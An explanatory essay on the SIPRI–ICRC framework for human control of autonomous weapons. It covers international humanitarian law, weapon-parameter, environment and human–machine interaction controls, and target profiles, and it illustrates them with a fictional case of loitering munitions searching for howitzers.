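# The SIPRI–ICRC framework for human control of autonomous weapons: weapon parameters, environment of use and human–machine interaction

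## What the SIPRI–ICRC framework is and why it was written

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In June 2020 two organisations jointly published a framework for keeping people in control of such weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that researches conflict and arms control. Its partner, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is a neutral humanitarian organisation that assists victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict.

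*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), sorts the means of control into three types. Weapon-parameter controls limit what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with what effects. Environment controls keep civilians and other protected people and objects out of the place of use, or confine the weapon to places without them. Human–machine interaction controls let people supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude that nearly every use of an autonomous weapon will need all three, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the place and the people using it.

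The report is mainly for government officials in law, defence and arms control, but the framework also has practical uses. Article 36 of Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies most of the rules described below, obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. A lawyer doing such a review can use the framework to ask which controls a lawful use would require. Procurement staff can write the controls into the technical requirements while the design can still be changed. A planner can test a proposed combination of controls against a particular attack. Diplomats can turn the controls into limits in a treaty or a standard.

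Diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons prompted the project. States had discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the GGE affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The group also recorded that it had not yet clarified what type and degree of human involvement this required. Delegations and experts favoured different phrases, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement", which Boulanin and colleagues treated as versions of the same concern. They chose "human control" partly because the term already had wide support, and partly because a requirement addressed to the people who use the weapon would not become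 outdated as technology changed, as a definition based on technology would.

### What the user does not know

Governments and humanitarian bodies largely agree on the core definition of an autonomous weapon, though they disagree about much else. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* notes that the US Department of Defense and the ICRC both count a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human intervention. Many weapons already in service meet this definition, including air-defence systems that can engage incoming missiles on their own.

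These weapons differ from others in that something in their surroundings triggers the attack. An AWS carries a target profile, a set of sensor characteristics such as shape, heat, weight or radar signature, and it attacks when its sensors register a match. The person who activates it therefore does not know which specific object it will strike, or exactly when or where within its area of operation. The ICRC (2021) later made this central to its formal position on AWS, writing that the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target.

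A pilot can fire a missile that locks onto a target and flies there unaided. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a defence of AWS by two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, classes this weapon as only semi-autonomous because the pilot picked the target. The pilot may have misidentified it, and a civilian car may drive into the blast, but the pilot did make a judgement about that object in its surroundings at that time. The user of an AWS makes one judgement in advance, and it has to hold for every attack the weapon might then carry out.

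In this framework, a "user" is anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the weapon, not only its operator. The law places its duties on the same people.

### The rules that users must apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs AWS as it governs any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

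Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expected before the attack. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but, through bad luck, causes fifteen. There is no breach so long as five would not have been excessive. It therefore matters a great deal how well-founded the expectation was, and the user of an AWS has to form it without knowing which target the weapon will find.

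The rule on precautions in attack requires users to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account.

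### Numbers, context and predictability

Boulanin and colleagues derive three difficulties from these rules.

They call the first the "numbers" challenge. An AWS acts by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile. Whether civilian harm is excessive, however, is a value judgement, and civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Armed forces do calculate part of the answer. They use the collateral damage estimate methodology to predict casualties from factors such as a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher, who favour AWS, have no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to do something similar. But they also explain that the estimate only determines how senior the approving officer must be, and that this officer must then weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

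The context challenge is that circumstances can change between the planning of an attack and the use of force. A house is a military objective while enemy troops are using it and may stop being one when they leave. A tank firing on friendly forces has more military value as a target than the same tank far behind the front. Designers write the target profile long before an attack, and users plan before activation, but whether a strike is lawful depends on the circumstances when force is applied. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats activation as the start of the attack, so the user is responsible for planning assumptions that must stay true until the weapon stops. Some assumptions are more lasting than others. A warship remains a military objective by its nature, but a bridge is one only through its use or location, so an assumption about a bridge can become false within an hour.

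People can apply the rules only if a weapon is predictable, since they cannot limit effects they cannot reasonably foresee. Even simple systems that follow fixed instructions of the form "if x happens, do y" can be hard to predict, because the designer knows what the weapon will do when x happens but not who will be nearby. Machine learning makes prediction harder. In *Operationalising human control*, a summary for military readers published by Grounded Curiosity, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina explains that such systems build their own rules from data, that some can keep changing during use, and that users often cannot find out why a given input led to a given output. Boulanin and colleagues set a standard of "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, without attaching a percentage to it.

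The SIPRI–ICRC report describes the three difficulties as interrelated, and in practice they are, but better engineering would not help equally with each. A better sensor makes a weapon more predictable, and it might detect that the troops have left the house. It cannot determine how many civilian deaths would have been acceptable in an attack on the house while the troops were still inside. Much of the disagreement about AWS is over whether better engineering will eventually solve that problem too.

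The case for human control is ethical and operational as well as legal. The ethical objection is to weakening the link between one person's intention and another person's death, and it is strongest when the weapon's targets are people. Commanders also have operational reasons to want control, because an unpredictable weapon may hit their own troops or work against their plan. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the legal, ethical and operational concerns all lead to the same three types of control, though they accept that ethics may require stricter limits than the law does, particularly on human targets.

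### The Stockholm workshop and its two schools

Before its joint project with SIPRI, the ICRC held a round table in June 2018 where specialists drew on experience with civilian autonomous systems to clarify the technical side of human control, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. The joint project centred on a workshop in Stockholm on 17–18 June 2019, and the acknowledgements list 29 speakers and participants. Participants worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as the target profile, the sensors and the presence of civilians to see how the necessary controls changed. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the project.

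Four people wrote up the results: Vincent Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson of SIPRI, Neil Davison of the ICRC, and Netta Goussac, a lawyer who moved from the ICRC to SIPRI in 2020. They state that the views are their own and not the official views of SIPRI, the ICRC or the funders, nor necessarily those of the workshop participants. The framework is therefore expert analysis without legal force, but it has some institutional backing. SIPRI's director signed the preface, which commends the work to governments on behalf of both organisations, and the ICRC put forward the three types of control in its own paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. Later ICRC and treaty texts have kept some parts of the framework and changed others. The peer review was not fully independent, since three of the five reviewers had also attended the workshop.

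The experts in Stockholm disagreed on whether the three difficulties are permanent. Boulanin and colleagues group the contributions into two broad schools, without attributing a position to any participant. The technology-orientated school holds that designers may one day overcome the difficulties. On this view, technology is the only limit on autonomy, and the more sophisticated the weapon, the less its user has to control during an attack. The other school sees the difficulties as evidence that the law itself limits autonomy. On this view, IHL requires judgements from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and users must keep making them however capable the weapon becomes.

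*Beyond the Ban*, an independent account, describes a similar split between "techno-optimists" and "techno-pessimists", but the pessimists there claim that AWS will never be capable of complying with IHL. The legal-limits school in Stockholm based its argument on whom the law addresses, not on a prediction about machines, so impressive test results would not refute it.

Boulanin and colleagues cite Schmitt and Thurnher as an example of the technology-orientated view. Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a force could program a weapon with a maximum acceptable level of civilian harm for each kind of target, say X for a tank. A human would decide in advance that X is generally proportionate. Because military advantage varies so much with context, X would have to be very conservative or adjustable. They think one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war, and they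 expect later systems to raise the limit themselves, for instance when facing a concentration of tanks. They add that the law requires attackers to act reasonably and does not require perfection of people or machines.

The other school can reply that whoever chose X was thinking of tanks in general, without knowing about the particular tank or the street where it is parked, and that an algorithm that adjusts X adds another step between the decision and anyone who can see the street. Schmitt and Thurnher partly concede the point for the near term, since they expect humans to keep making the actual proportionality decision by choosing where to launch the weapon, how to program it and when to revise its criteria remotely.

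That concession largely explains why both schools could accept the same list of measures. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing against a ban on AWS seven years before the framework was published, argue that a weapon that cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants may still be lawful in a place without civilians. Its users must then be able to confine it to that place, and arguably to limit its running time too, because few areas stay empty of civilians for good. Their article includes all three types of control. Choosing an empty place is an environment control, the limits on area and time are weapon-parameter controls, and revising the criteria remotely during the mission requires human–machine interaction.

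The schools disagree about why the measures are necessary, and therefore about how long they will be. Those who trust in technology think controls make up for the weapons' present shortcomings, so users can relax them as the weapons improve. Those who see legal limits think people need controls to carry out duties that no technical improvement will remove. The disagreement matters less for weapons that an armed force might field now, because both sides would expect users to apply all three types of control, but it matters a great deal to anyone drafting a treaty meant to last for decades. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* acknowledges that views differ on how far the measures follow from existing IHL, and recommends that states work this out among themselves. Boulanin and Goussac returned to the question a year later, with Bruun, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian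 Law* (2021).

Boulanin and colleagues also reviewed weapons already in service and found that armed forces were using the same three types of control. An air-defence system, for example, attacks only predefined kinds of object, its users warn civilian aircraft and ships away while it is active, and a person monitors it and can intervene. This makes it harder to dismiss the framework as an unrealistic legal ideal. However, existing systems do narrow jobs in narrow circumstances, so practice with them is weaker evidence about a weapon that roams over a town for hours.

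### The ten measures

A control measure is any constraint on an AWS or its use that helps users foresee and limit what the weapon does. Boulanin and colleagues divide the three types into ten measures in the diagram that summarises their model.

Weapon-parameter controls:

1. Limit the types of target that the weapon may attack.
2. Limit the area in which it operates and the time for which it stays active.
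3. Control its effects, for example through the type and number of munitions it can deliver.
4. Require a fail-safe mechanism, a built-in function that stops, returns or destroys the weapon when it malfunctions or leaves its set limits.

Environment controls:

5. Maintain an understanding of the situation in the place of use.
6. Exclude protected persons and objects from that place.
7. Use exclusion zones, physical barriers and warnings.

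Human–machine interaction controls:

8. Ensure that people supervise the weapon.
9. Ensure that they can intervene and deactivate it.
10. Train the users.

The boundaries between the groups are loose, and the SIPRI–ICRC report acknowledges that the first two overlap. A short running time, for example, is a setting on the weapon, but it is useful largely because it gives the surroundings less time to change. The report gives no figures for any of the ten measures, such as a maximum area or number of hours, on the grounds that fixing criteria for human control in technical detail would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive.

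## Defining the attack, its users and the moments when control can be applied

An assessment under the SIPRI–ICRC framework starts from one specific attack, because a weapon that needs few controls in one place may need many in another. In the fictional example used at every later step, a brigade is under fire from self-propelled howitzers, which are artillery guns on tracked vehicles. The howitzers move after firing, so the brigade never knows for long where they are. Its commander considers launching four loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it, destroying themselves. The four would search 50 km² for 30 minutes and attack whatever matched their target profile for a howitzer. Aerial images from that morning show six civilian tracked machines in the area, such as bulldozers and crawler tractors.

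A howitzer is a military objective by its nature, so it will not lose that status while the munitions are in the air, as a house or a bridge might. The main legal danger in this case is that a munition mistakes a bulldozer for a howitzer, or hits a howitzer with civilians close by. The type of weapon is realistic, since in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues described loitering munitions as the only real form of offensive AWS then deployed.

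### Four questions and a two-part requirement

Boulanin and colleagues break human control down into four questions: who is in control, what they control, when they exercise control, and how.

The "who" could be the operator, the commander in charge of the attack, people elsewhere in the command structure, or some combination. Boulanin and colleagues choose a combination because several people shape any attack. In the howitzer case, a planner draws the search area and sets the 30 minutes, the commander approves the launch, and an operator carries it out and may watch what follows. Sharing the work in this way may make each person feel less responsible for the result. A year later, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac still considered it unclear whether one person or several are responsible for employing an AWS, and how their individual contributions fit together.

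The lawyer Paola Gaeta argues that criminal law could not treat a strike by an "intelligent" AWS as an act of the weapon itself. In her view, the user always carries out the material act of an unlawful attack, even when the weapon engages something the user did not intend. If she is right, a strike on a bulldozer is the user's act, but whether the user is guilty of a crime also depends on their state of mind.

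People could be required to control the weapon as a whole, its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or the consequences of the specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues choose the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that use, because the consequences generally depend on how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. For example, all four munitions could work as designed and still kill a tractor driver who had stopped beside a howitzer.

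The three types of control describe how control can be applied. Most of this step deals with when it can be applied, because that depends on what counts as the attack.

Boulanin and colleagues also set out an overall requirement with two parts. First, users need "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, which requires a sufficient understanding of both the weapon and the place. Second, users must exercise "judgement and intent" in the use of force in specific attacks, which means they need effective influence over how the weapon functions in each attack.

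An attack can meet one part and fail the other. Suppose tests show that the munitions never mistake a bulldozer for a howitzer, and the brigade launches them automatically whenever enemy artillery opens fire. Its staff may be reasonably certain about the effects, but nobody has exercised judgement about this attack. Or suppose an operator watches the video from each munition and can call off its dive, but does not know why the software picks one vehicle over another. The operator exercises judgement without much certainty about what the weapon will do next.

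The second part is more controversial, for a reason similar to the one that divided the Stockholm workshop. The automatic launch is a problem for those who think IHL requires people to make certain evaluations themselves, but not for those who think it regulates only effects. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found that IHL gives no general answer on the type and degree of human involvement it requires, so an assessor who applies the second part is taking a side in this dispute.

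### When the attack begins

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply mostly to "attacks", which Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. With a rifle, it rarely matters exactly when the act of violence begins, because the bullet arrives almost as soon as the soldier fires. With the four munitions, up to half an hour may pass between launch and strike, and with other weapons the gap may be weeks.

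Boulanin and colleagues take an attack to start when the weapon is activated. They argue that from that moment any person or object in the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered", even if the sensors have not yet found it. On another interpretation, an attack begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a person or object as a target. Boulanin and colleagues record the objection that an act can qualify as an attack before its consequences occur.

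The phrase "directly endangered" comes from a 1982 survey by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, whose members generally felt that there was an attack whenever a mine directly endangered a person. This test supports the activation view in the howitzer case, because the civilian machines are already in the area at launch. But a mine on an empty road endangers nobody until someone approaches, perhaps weeks later, so a lawyer could use the same test to date the attack from the approach.

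The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 also dates the attack from activation, but for different reasons, and it acknowledges that views diverge. It cites Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules usually reserved for attacks apply as soon as someone emplaces a mine. That precedent does cover the empty road. The ICRC also argues that people must make the legal assessments, and that they can make them only before activation because an AWS needs no human afterwards. This second argument is weaker, because a person supervising the weapon can reassess during the flight and call off a strike, and the ICRC itself notes that human operators supervise almost all of today's AWS in real time. The argument is strongest for a weapon that its users can no longer contact.

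For a weapon that searches for 30 minutes, the choice between the two views changes fairly little. If the attack begins at launch, the brigade must complete its checks before launch, and the checks must cover all 50 km² and the whole half hour. The staff must do everything feasible to verify that the munitions will strike howitzers, estimate the civilian harm and decide whether other means would cause less. This is demanding but possible. The images are a few hours old, and the planners can consider where the six machines are likely to be at that time of day. They must also consider what might enter the area. A crawler tractor moving at 10 km/h covers five kilometres in 30 minutes, so one outside the area at launch could be deep inside it before the search ends. Once the munitions are in the air, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies too. If a patrol reports that the howitzers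 have left and a road crew has arrived, the users must do what they feasibly can to stop the munitions.

If the attack begins only when the weapon detects a target, the launch is not yet an attack, and the checks are required in the seconds between detection and dive. Nobody can weigh civilian lives against military advantage that quickly, so a careful brigade would make the checks before launch anyway.

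The two views diverge much more for a weapon that lies beside a road for thirty days and fires at any howitzer that passes. It is active for 1,440 times as long as the munitions. On the activation view, its users must foresee on the first day every strike it might carry out that month. In that time farmers may start a harvest with tracked machines, displaced families may begin to use the road, or the enemy crews may surrender. The duty to cancel also lasts all month, so someone has to monitor the road and be able to switch the weapon off. Users who can neither foresee the strikes nor monitor the road would have to shorten the period, close the road to civilians or choose a different weapon.

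On the detection view, the same weapon is easier to justify. There is no attack until a vehicle triggers the weapon, so before then the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies, but the specific checks do not. When a vehicle does arrive, the circumstances that count are those of that moment, not a forecast made several weeks earlier. This is an advantage, because the legal test depends on the circumstances ruling at the time. But unless someone is watching the road, either the software assesses those circumstances or nobody does. Those who expect machines to make such assessments one day may accept that, but for anyone who thinks the law's obligations fall on people, it defeats the purpose of the rule.

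The activation view implies that long operation is a legal problem from the first day, and the ICRC says so explicitly. It expects users to assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and the whole active period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes, and says they can do this only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac are more cautious. They include how far in advance users may make their evaluations among the questions that states still have to answer.

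### One attack or several

Deciding when an attack begins does not settle how much activity counts as part of it. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, calls this question of scope an underappreciated part of the controversy. If each shot is an attack and a commander must make a legal determination for every attack, AWS become impossible to use. If each activation is one attack, a single determination can permit extensive autonomous activity. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, a summary of Kwik's work, gives an example in which the same commander has launched 13 attacks counting by shots or 8 counting by targets.

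Whether several strikes count as one attack or as separate attacks matters for proportionality. Suppose a commander expects each of four strikes to destroy one howitzer, and expects the first three to harm no civilians and the fourth to kill three. If the strikes are one attack, the commander weighs three deaths against four howitzers. If they are separate attacks, the commander must assess the fourth alone and weigh three deaths against one howitzer.

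Kwik rejects both extremes and proposes grouping engagements close together in time and space into a single attack. The grouping would also determine how often the commander's duty to verify or cancel arises. Four strikes within half an hour in one search area could reasonably count as one attack. Strikes on the third and the twenty-seventh day of a month probably would not, and the user of the roadside weapon would then have to repeat the checks in between.

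The ICRC prefers a narrower definition, under which each instance of an AWS selecting and engaging a specific person or object is a separate attack that starts at activation. The howitzer case could therefore involve four attacks, all starting before any munition has found a target. Users can still employ AWS under this definition because they can assess all four possible strikes together before launch, but they cannot use the military value of one strike to justify the civilian harm of another.

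### From study to post-use review

People make decisions that affect an attack long before anyone activates the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues take a list of phases from the GGE's 2018 report. They refer to five phases but list six, numbered from 0 to 5:

- Phase 0 is study. Officials set the technical requirements, for example that users must be able to limit the munitions' search area and flight time. A national directive, such as the US Department of Defense's on autonomy in weapon systems, can lay down requirements for every AWS that the country develops.
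- Phase 1 is research and development. Engineers settle the sensors, the software and the operator's screen, and they have to think ahead to the places where a brigade would use them. Lawyers can help turn legal requirements into engineering decisions.
- Phase 2 is acquisition. The armed force tests and evaluates the weapon and completes the legal review. Trials with future users show whether operators can follow what the munitions are doing, while the force can still change the design.
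- Phase 3 is deployment, which runs from training and standard procedures to mission planning. The 50 km² and the 30 minutes are decisions of this phase.
- Phase 4 is use, from activation until the attack is over or someone aborts it.
- Phase 5 is post-use review. If a munition hit a tractor, the brigade should find out why before it launches any more.

If an attack begins at activation, it covers the same period as phase 4, but if it begins at detection, most of phase 4 would pass before any attack had begun.

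Boulanin and colleagues argue that an assessor should first work out what control is required when using the weapon in a specific attack, and then what the earlier phases must deliver to make that control possible. If the operator of the munitions must be able to call off a dive, for instance, engineers must provide the means in phase 1, and trials in phase 2 must show that operators can use it in time. Boulanin and colleagues criticise a tendency in the diplomatic talks to treat the phases as a linear sequence in which control matters equally at every point.

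*Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides obligations more simply, into those before, during and after an attack. It also notes "blurred lines" in the approach that follows a weapon through its life cycle.

In one diagram, Boulanin and colleagues reduce the phases to three stages (design, deployment and use) and divide the control measures among them. Designers limit the target type and profile, let users restrict area and time, build in fail-safe mechanisms, and provide the technical means to supervise the weapon and switch it off. In deployment, planners set the limits for the mission and decide how people will supervise the weapon and when they should intervene. During use, people continue to supervise the weapon and can veto a strike or take back control. The measures for the environment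 are to maintain an understanding of the place, exclude protected people and objects, and enforce exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.

An engineer can do little about those last measures years in advance, because nobody yet knows where the weapon will be used. Supervision, by contrast, depends on every stage. On the morning of the attack, a brigade cannot decide to supervise munitions that were built without a communication link, but it can still decide not to launch them, to limit the search to a smaller area, or to wait until the six machines have gone.

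### Whether programming is already human control

Some of this reasoning depends on a distinction between the people who build the weapon and the people who use it, and not everyone accepts that the distinction matters for control. After a March 2018 round table in Melbourne, a writer on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, whose posts do not represent the ICRC's position, argued that autonomous control is itself a form of human control. In the writer's view, an AWS makes no decisions and takes nothing over from anyone, because unless it malfunctions, it follows a process that people defined when they wrote its software. A commander who chooses between an AWS and a manually operated weapon is therefore choosing between a human decision made live and a human decision process defined earlier and stored as code.

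On this view, meaningful control consists of whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. These measures do not always need to include a person who supervises the weapon. The writer accepts that human dignity or the public conscience might be reasons to require human involvement anyway, but thinks states should then make it a separate requirement and not call it control.

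Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, because users need those measures to make judgements about the specific attack. They cite a 2019 ICRC statement that control during design will not be enough because real operational environments are so variable and unpredictable.

The reply is right about the howitzer case. The programmers may have written an excellent profile of a howitzer, and the munitions may follow it faithfully, so in that sense the programmers control what happens. But the planners and the commander know that six civilian machines are working in the area that morning, which the programmers could not have known when they wrote the profile. This holds even if software is a human decision stored as code, because that decision was about howitzers in general and the legal assessment concerns this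 particular attack.

The programming argument is even harder to defend for systems that learn. One reader of the blog post asked how programmers could control what a machine learns after they have finished programming it. The writer replied that developers would have to constrain what behaviour the system could learn, and validate the result as they would any other program. The writer also conceded that some questions had no full answer yet, including whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned significant new behaviour. If nobody can limit what the system will learn, programming is a poor form of control even by the writer's own standard, which allows an AWS only as far as its users can show that it stays within the law.

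Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, offers a better argument for counting earlier decisions. He argues that target selection in military doctrine has several stages, in which people narrow a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria, so neither identification nor selection is fully automated even with a genuinely autonomous weapon. This describes the howitzer case well, because the brigade has narrowed the candidates from everything on the battlefield to howitzers, then to howitzers in one area, then to howitzers found there within half an hour.

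Users who know about the attack do much of that narrowing, though not the programming, and the framework gives them credit for it. But the munitions still make the final selection of one particular vehicle from whatever matches the profile, and at that step a munition could mistake a bulldozer for a howitzer. The users' earlier narrowing is more valuable the fewer such mistakes it leaves room for. It is less valuable with the roadside weapon, because new candidates keep arriving for a month.

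Boulanin and colleagues accept that, against objects and in some narrow circumstances, limits on the weapon and where it is used may give users enough certainty without live supervision. But they require the people who know about the six machines to judge whether this launch, over this area and for these 30 minutes, is acceptable, and to have the means to act on that judgement.

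## Limiting targets, area, duration and effects

Weapon-parameter controls are settings that people choose before the brigade launches anything. Designers decide what counts as a howitzer and how large the warhead is. Planners choose the 50 km² area, the 30-minute duration and the number of munitions. Someone also decides what a munition does if it strays or breaks down.

Armed forces already rely heavily on these limits. In its 2019 report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the ICRC cited a SIPRI survey of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The autonomous weapons in use at the time attacked only objects and vehicles, mostly for limited periods, and the vast majority could not move. The howitzer munitions would be less constrained than most of these weapons because they roam.

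Boulanin and colleagues doubt that weapon-parameter controls alone would be enough in most combat today. People choose the settings in advance, based only on what they know or guess at the time.

### Target type and target profile

A target type is a category people use, such as "enemy self-propelled howitzer". A target profile is the set of features that sensors can measure in its place, perhaps a hot engine, tracks, a certain length and a long barrel. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper from the British non-profit Article 36, proposed building rules around these profiles. Designers write the profile, and planners may be able to choose among several stored ones.

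Objects other than the intended targets will also fit the profile. Elizabeth Minor and Moyes call these "remainder objects" in a chapter of *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (FUNAG, 2020). An anti-vehicle mine, for example, treats any weight above roughly 150 kg as a military vehicle, so its remainder objects include many civilian vehicles. A ship's missile-defence system identifies incoming missiles by their radar signature, speed and heading, which some aircraft share. In the howitzer case, the six civilian tracked machines may be remainder objects.

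Designers can reduce the number of civilian objects that match a target profile by adding criteria. A profile that requires a long barrel as well as tracks and a hot engine will exclude most bulldozers. It may still match a drilling rig with its mast lowered, and it will now miss a howitzer whose barrel is under a camouflage net. Each added criterion is likely to make the weapon miss some real targets, so militaries have a reason to stop adding them.

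Narrow target profiles have succeeded most clearly against radar. Amanda Wall, a US State Department lawyer who spoke at the FUNAG seminar, noted that many states have used weapons that detect the specific signals of enemy radars. These frequencies generally do not occur in nature or among civilian objects, so few other things match the profile. But a howitzer's heat and outline resemble those of other heavy machines, which weakens the case for munitions that target howitzers.

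Boulanin and colleagues also mention no-strike lists, which mark objects or areas such as schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be as off limits. Such a list depends on someone having mapped the place beforehand, so it would protect a village school inside the 50 km² but not a crawler tractor, which moves around.

### Military by nature and military by use

A target profile that always identified objects correctly could still be wrong about whether an object is a lawful target, because the law counts some objects as military objectives by their nature and others by their use.

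A warship is the standard example of an object that is military by nature. Its hull, radar signature and size are characteristic of a warship, and it keeps them in port, at anchor and under way. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes assume, when activating a weapon, that everything matching its target profile will be a military objective. The profile must be limited to objects that are military by nature, and the user must be reasonably certain that their status will not change while the weapon operates. Incoming missiles easily meet both conditions.

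A bridge becomes a military objective if, for example, an enemy column needs it to bring up ammunition and destroying it would offer a definite advantage at the time. A sensor that measures the bridge's length, shape and material will return the same match on the day the column crosses and on the day after, when only farm traffic uses it. An object can also be a military objective by purpose, meaning its intended future use, which a sensor cannot measure. The ICRC (2026) describes the cues that identify objects of both kinds as context-dependent and "ill-suited to generalized target profiles".

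Engineers could also encode use in the target profile. A weapon might attack only vehicles that it has detected firing, or a bridge only when it counts ten tanks on it. This would narrow the profile, but detecting that a use has ended is harder than detecting that it has begun. After the last tank has crossed, an empty bridge might mean that the column has finished with it or that a second column is an hour away. The answer depends on the enemy's plans and on the brigade's own, so Boulanin and colleagues say that assumptions about a bridge cannot stay valid without real-time control over the place of use.

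The howitzers are military by nature, so the brigade mostly avoids this problem. But if a crew climbs out and surrenders beside its vehicle, the howitzer is still a military objective while the people next to it are now protected. And if the brigade's own infantry captures a howitzer during the half hour, it will still match the munitions' target profile.

### Errors of recognition

Outsiders can rarely find out how often a particular weapon matches the wrong object. Minor and Moyes point out that the exact parameters of many target profiles are commercially or militarily sensitive, which makes it harder for others to evaluate how well the profiles work. The error rates used below for the howitzer munitions are therefore invented.

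Even a manufacturer's own figure would need careful reading. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A munition might misidentify 2% of civilian machines across all its trials but do much worse on a wet evening against a type of pile-driver that the trials did not include. Machine-learning image recognition adds to the difficulty. The ICRC warns that such systems do not understand meaning or context and so make mistakes that a human never would. Minor and Moyes add that experiments with these techniques often produce false matches that seem unrelated to the task.

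Testing can narrow the uncertainty, but it takes many trials. Suppose the manufacturer claims an error rate of at most 0.5% for each look at a civilian machine. Testers would need roughly 600 error-free looks to support that claim with the usual 95% confidence, because a system with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would still get through 600 looks without an error about 5% of the time (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). A claim of at most 2% would need about 150.

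The test passes would also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Six hundred passes over the same six bulldozers in a dry training area would be weak evidence of how it responds to other machines in wet fields. According to Wall, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires tests "under realistic conditions" before forces field weapons that use autonomy in new ways. That requirement is right, but nobody can test every condition for a weapon that forces may send almost anywhere.

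### People as targets

Whether a target profile describes people has a moral significance that the other settings lack. The oldest profile of this kind is the anti-personnel mine's. Minor and Moyes note that the mine encodes "soldier" as a weight above about 10 kg, a description that also fits every civilian heavier than that, many animals and most vehicles.

Better sensors would improve on the mine, but weight and shape do not determine whether a person is a lawful target. A person's legal status can change in seconds, while a vehicle's may stay the same for years. A soldier who surrenders, or is left defenceless by wounds, stops being a lawful target at that moment, and a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in hostilities. In *Targeting people*, another paper for Article 36, Brehm (2019) stresses that the duty to verify targets covers these protections too, and that the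 law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The ethical case would still hold if the legal problem were solved. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish arguments about results from arguments about how people decide to use force. Arguments about results concern whether AWS would put civilians at greater or lesser risk, which could vary from one attack to the next. Arguments about the decision start from responsibility. A person who decides to kill should be able to give reasons for it, and others should be able to contest those reasons. The user of an anti-personnel AWS can give reasons for activating it in a certain valley, but not for killing one man rather than the man beside him, because the user never considered either of them.

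A further objection is that encoding a human being as a set of data points treats the person as a thing. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a CCW meeting in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects". Another objection is that an AWS cannot show mercy. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy and still choose not to, for instance because the enemy is a frightened boy running away, but an AWS applies force whenever the data match. Engineers might program it to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but they would have to write that rule in advance, and the weapon could not spare someone for a reason that nobody foresaw.

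If an AWS killed fewer civilians than frightened or exhausted soldiers do, the argument from results would favour using it, and a commander might also feel morally bound to use it to protect their own troops. People who object to the process could accept all of this and still object, so better performance will not settle the disagreement. A serious reply to them is that artillery already kills people whose faces nobody sees. But someone chooses to fire artillery at a particular place and time, whereas the user of an AWS does not choose exactly where or when it will strike. Boulanin and colleagues concede that similar concerns arise with non-autonomous weapons when attackers rely too heavily on data such as a phone signal.

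The howitzer case raises the most awkward objection, because self-propelled howitzers have crews. The target profile would describe only the vehicle, but the munitions would also kill people whom no user had individually considered. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical concerns extend to people inside or near target objects. They add that a strict version of the argument would generally rule out AWS, except perhaps against uninhabited military targets such as missiles and drones.

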